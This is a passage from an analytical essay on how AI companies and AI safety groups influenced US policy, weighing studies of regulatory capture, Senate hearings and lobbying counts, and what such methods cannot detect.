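Birhane and colleagues (2026) coded 249 instances of capture in 100 news articles for *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. This gives a much broader range of examples than interviews do, but reporters write about the meetings they hear of, and they are more likely to hear of some companies than others. Labeling an event as capture also assumes that it changed policy or was likely to, which is the point in dispute. A count of instances also can't show how often companies tried to influence policy and failed. In 2025, for example, several large companies wanted to stop states from regulating AI, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 against them.

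Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on the oversight of AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. They used stories about what AI was and where it was going to present some forms of regulation as natural and others as unworkable or even anti-American.

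Her account shows how witnesses can narrow a debate without asking for any particular law, an influence that counting comments would miss. But industry witnesses do not all take the same side. The last of the six hearings was for insiders, and its witnesses included Helen Toner, who had helped found CSET and had since left OpenAI's board after voting to remove its chief executive. The results also do not clearly show industry control. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, and Sam Altman, who testified at the first hearing, both favoured licensing advanced AI, but Congress did not adopt it.

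The most quoted numbers come from lobbying disclosures, which show that about 3,570 federal lobbyists worked on AI issues in 2025. By that year, according to the Washington Examiner, 15 Horizon fellows had worked in congressional offices, so the lobbyists outnumbered them by more than 200 to one. This weakens the idea that a foundation is taking over Washington, but the comparison is uneven because a fellow on a senator's staff may help decide what the senator proposes, while most lobbyists have to ask for a meeting.

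The total also counts someone who spent a day on an AI clause in a defence bill the same as someone who worked for OpenAI all year, and it includes lobbyists for groups that want stricter rules. Lobbyists have to report their clients, the subjects they worked on and which chambers and agencies they contacted, but not which side they took or which officials they met. Organisations also hire lobbyists once the government begins to act, so a rise in the number may result from AI reaching the agenda as well as influence what happens next. The count excludes election spending.

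### Did the safety experts fail?

Most of this research is about companies. Nobody has counted AI safety groups' attempts to influence policy in the same way, so the studies cannot show which side had more success. The journalists who wrote about Open Philanthropy's network thought it had become very powerful, while others argue that AI safety experts failed to gain any lasting influence.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. Carvão and colleagues found that industry's 2025 comments on the federal AI Action Plan, except Anthropic's, largely lacked advocacy for safety. The resulting plan put no limits on high-risk uses, and IAPP found only slight gestures toward such limits.

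The plan did support research into how AI systems work, so that people can control them better, and more testing of their reliability. Safety researchers had wanted both for years, and IFP found both among the organisations' recommendations. But the caution about companies applies here too, because others, including the armed forces, also wanted reliable AI.

The answer also depends on the date. In August 2025 a researcher would probably have called the experts' campaign a failure at the federal level. By December 2026 six companies had promised to hire outside auditors, and a presidential task force had asked for advice on the control of AI models. Measured by posts in the White House, the experts lost most of their influence in January 2025, but they may have kept some influence over which proposals officials turn to when something goes wrong. Yet audits and testing are ordinary tools in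 banking and computer security, and officials alarmed by AI models that could hack might have thought of them without the experts. I think the argument is right about offices and directives, but its claim about ideas is unproven.

### What the studies miss

None of these methods would have detected the breakfast at which Tarun Chhabra and Jason Matheny discussed chips with the head of export controls, or the calls that reportedly delayed Trump's order in May 2026. Researchers know of them because someone told a reporter, often anonymously. Conversations that nobody wanted to describe remain unknown, and researchers have no reason to think the ones that became public are typical.

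The influence of staff is nearly as hard to observe. In the email experiment, a click may have come from an assistant who never mentioned the email to the legislator. Leach's transcripts leave out the work of the subcommittee's staff, who are in the best position to shape a hearing because they choose the witnesses, brief the senators and draft many of the questions beforehand. This omission matters especially for AI, because one side of the argument has invested in supplying staff, while the other has mainly paid lobbyists.

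Proposals that nobody makes are hard to study. In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that power also includes keeping awkward issues from coming up for decision. Clinton's infrastructure commission wrote in 1997 that it had "consciously avoided" proposing significant new regulation, but such decisions usually go unrecorded. If an official drops a rule from the first draft because he expects companies to fight it, the companies never have to comment or lobby, and a researcher who compares the final text with the public record will see no conflict. Safety groups may also have dropped proposals because they expected to lose access by making them.

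Historians may eventually learn more about some of these questions. The public can begin requesting records from Biden's White House in January 2030 under the Presidential Records Act, although a president can keep some kinds closed for up to twelve years after leaving office. Drafts of the 2023 order with dates and marginal comments would show which sentences RAND added.
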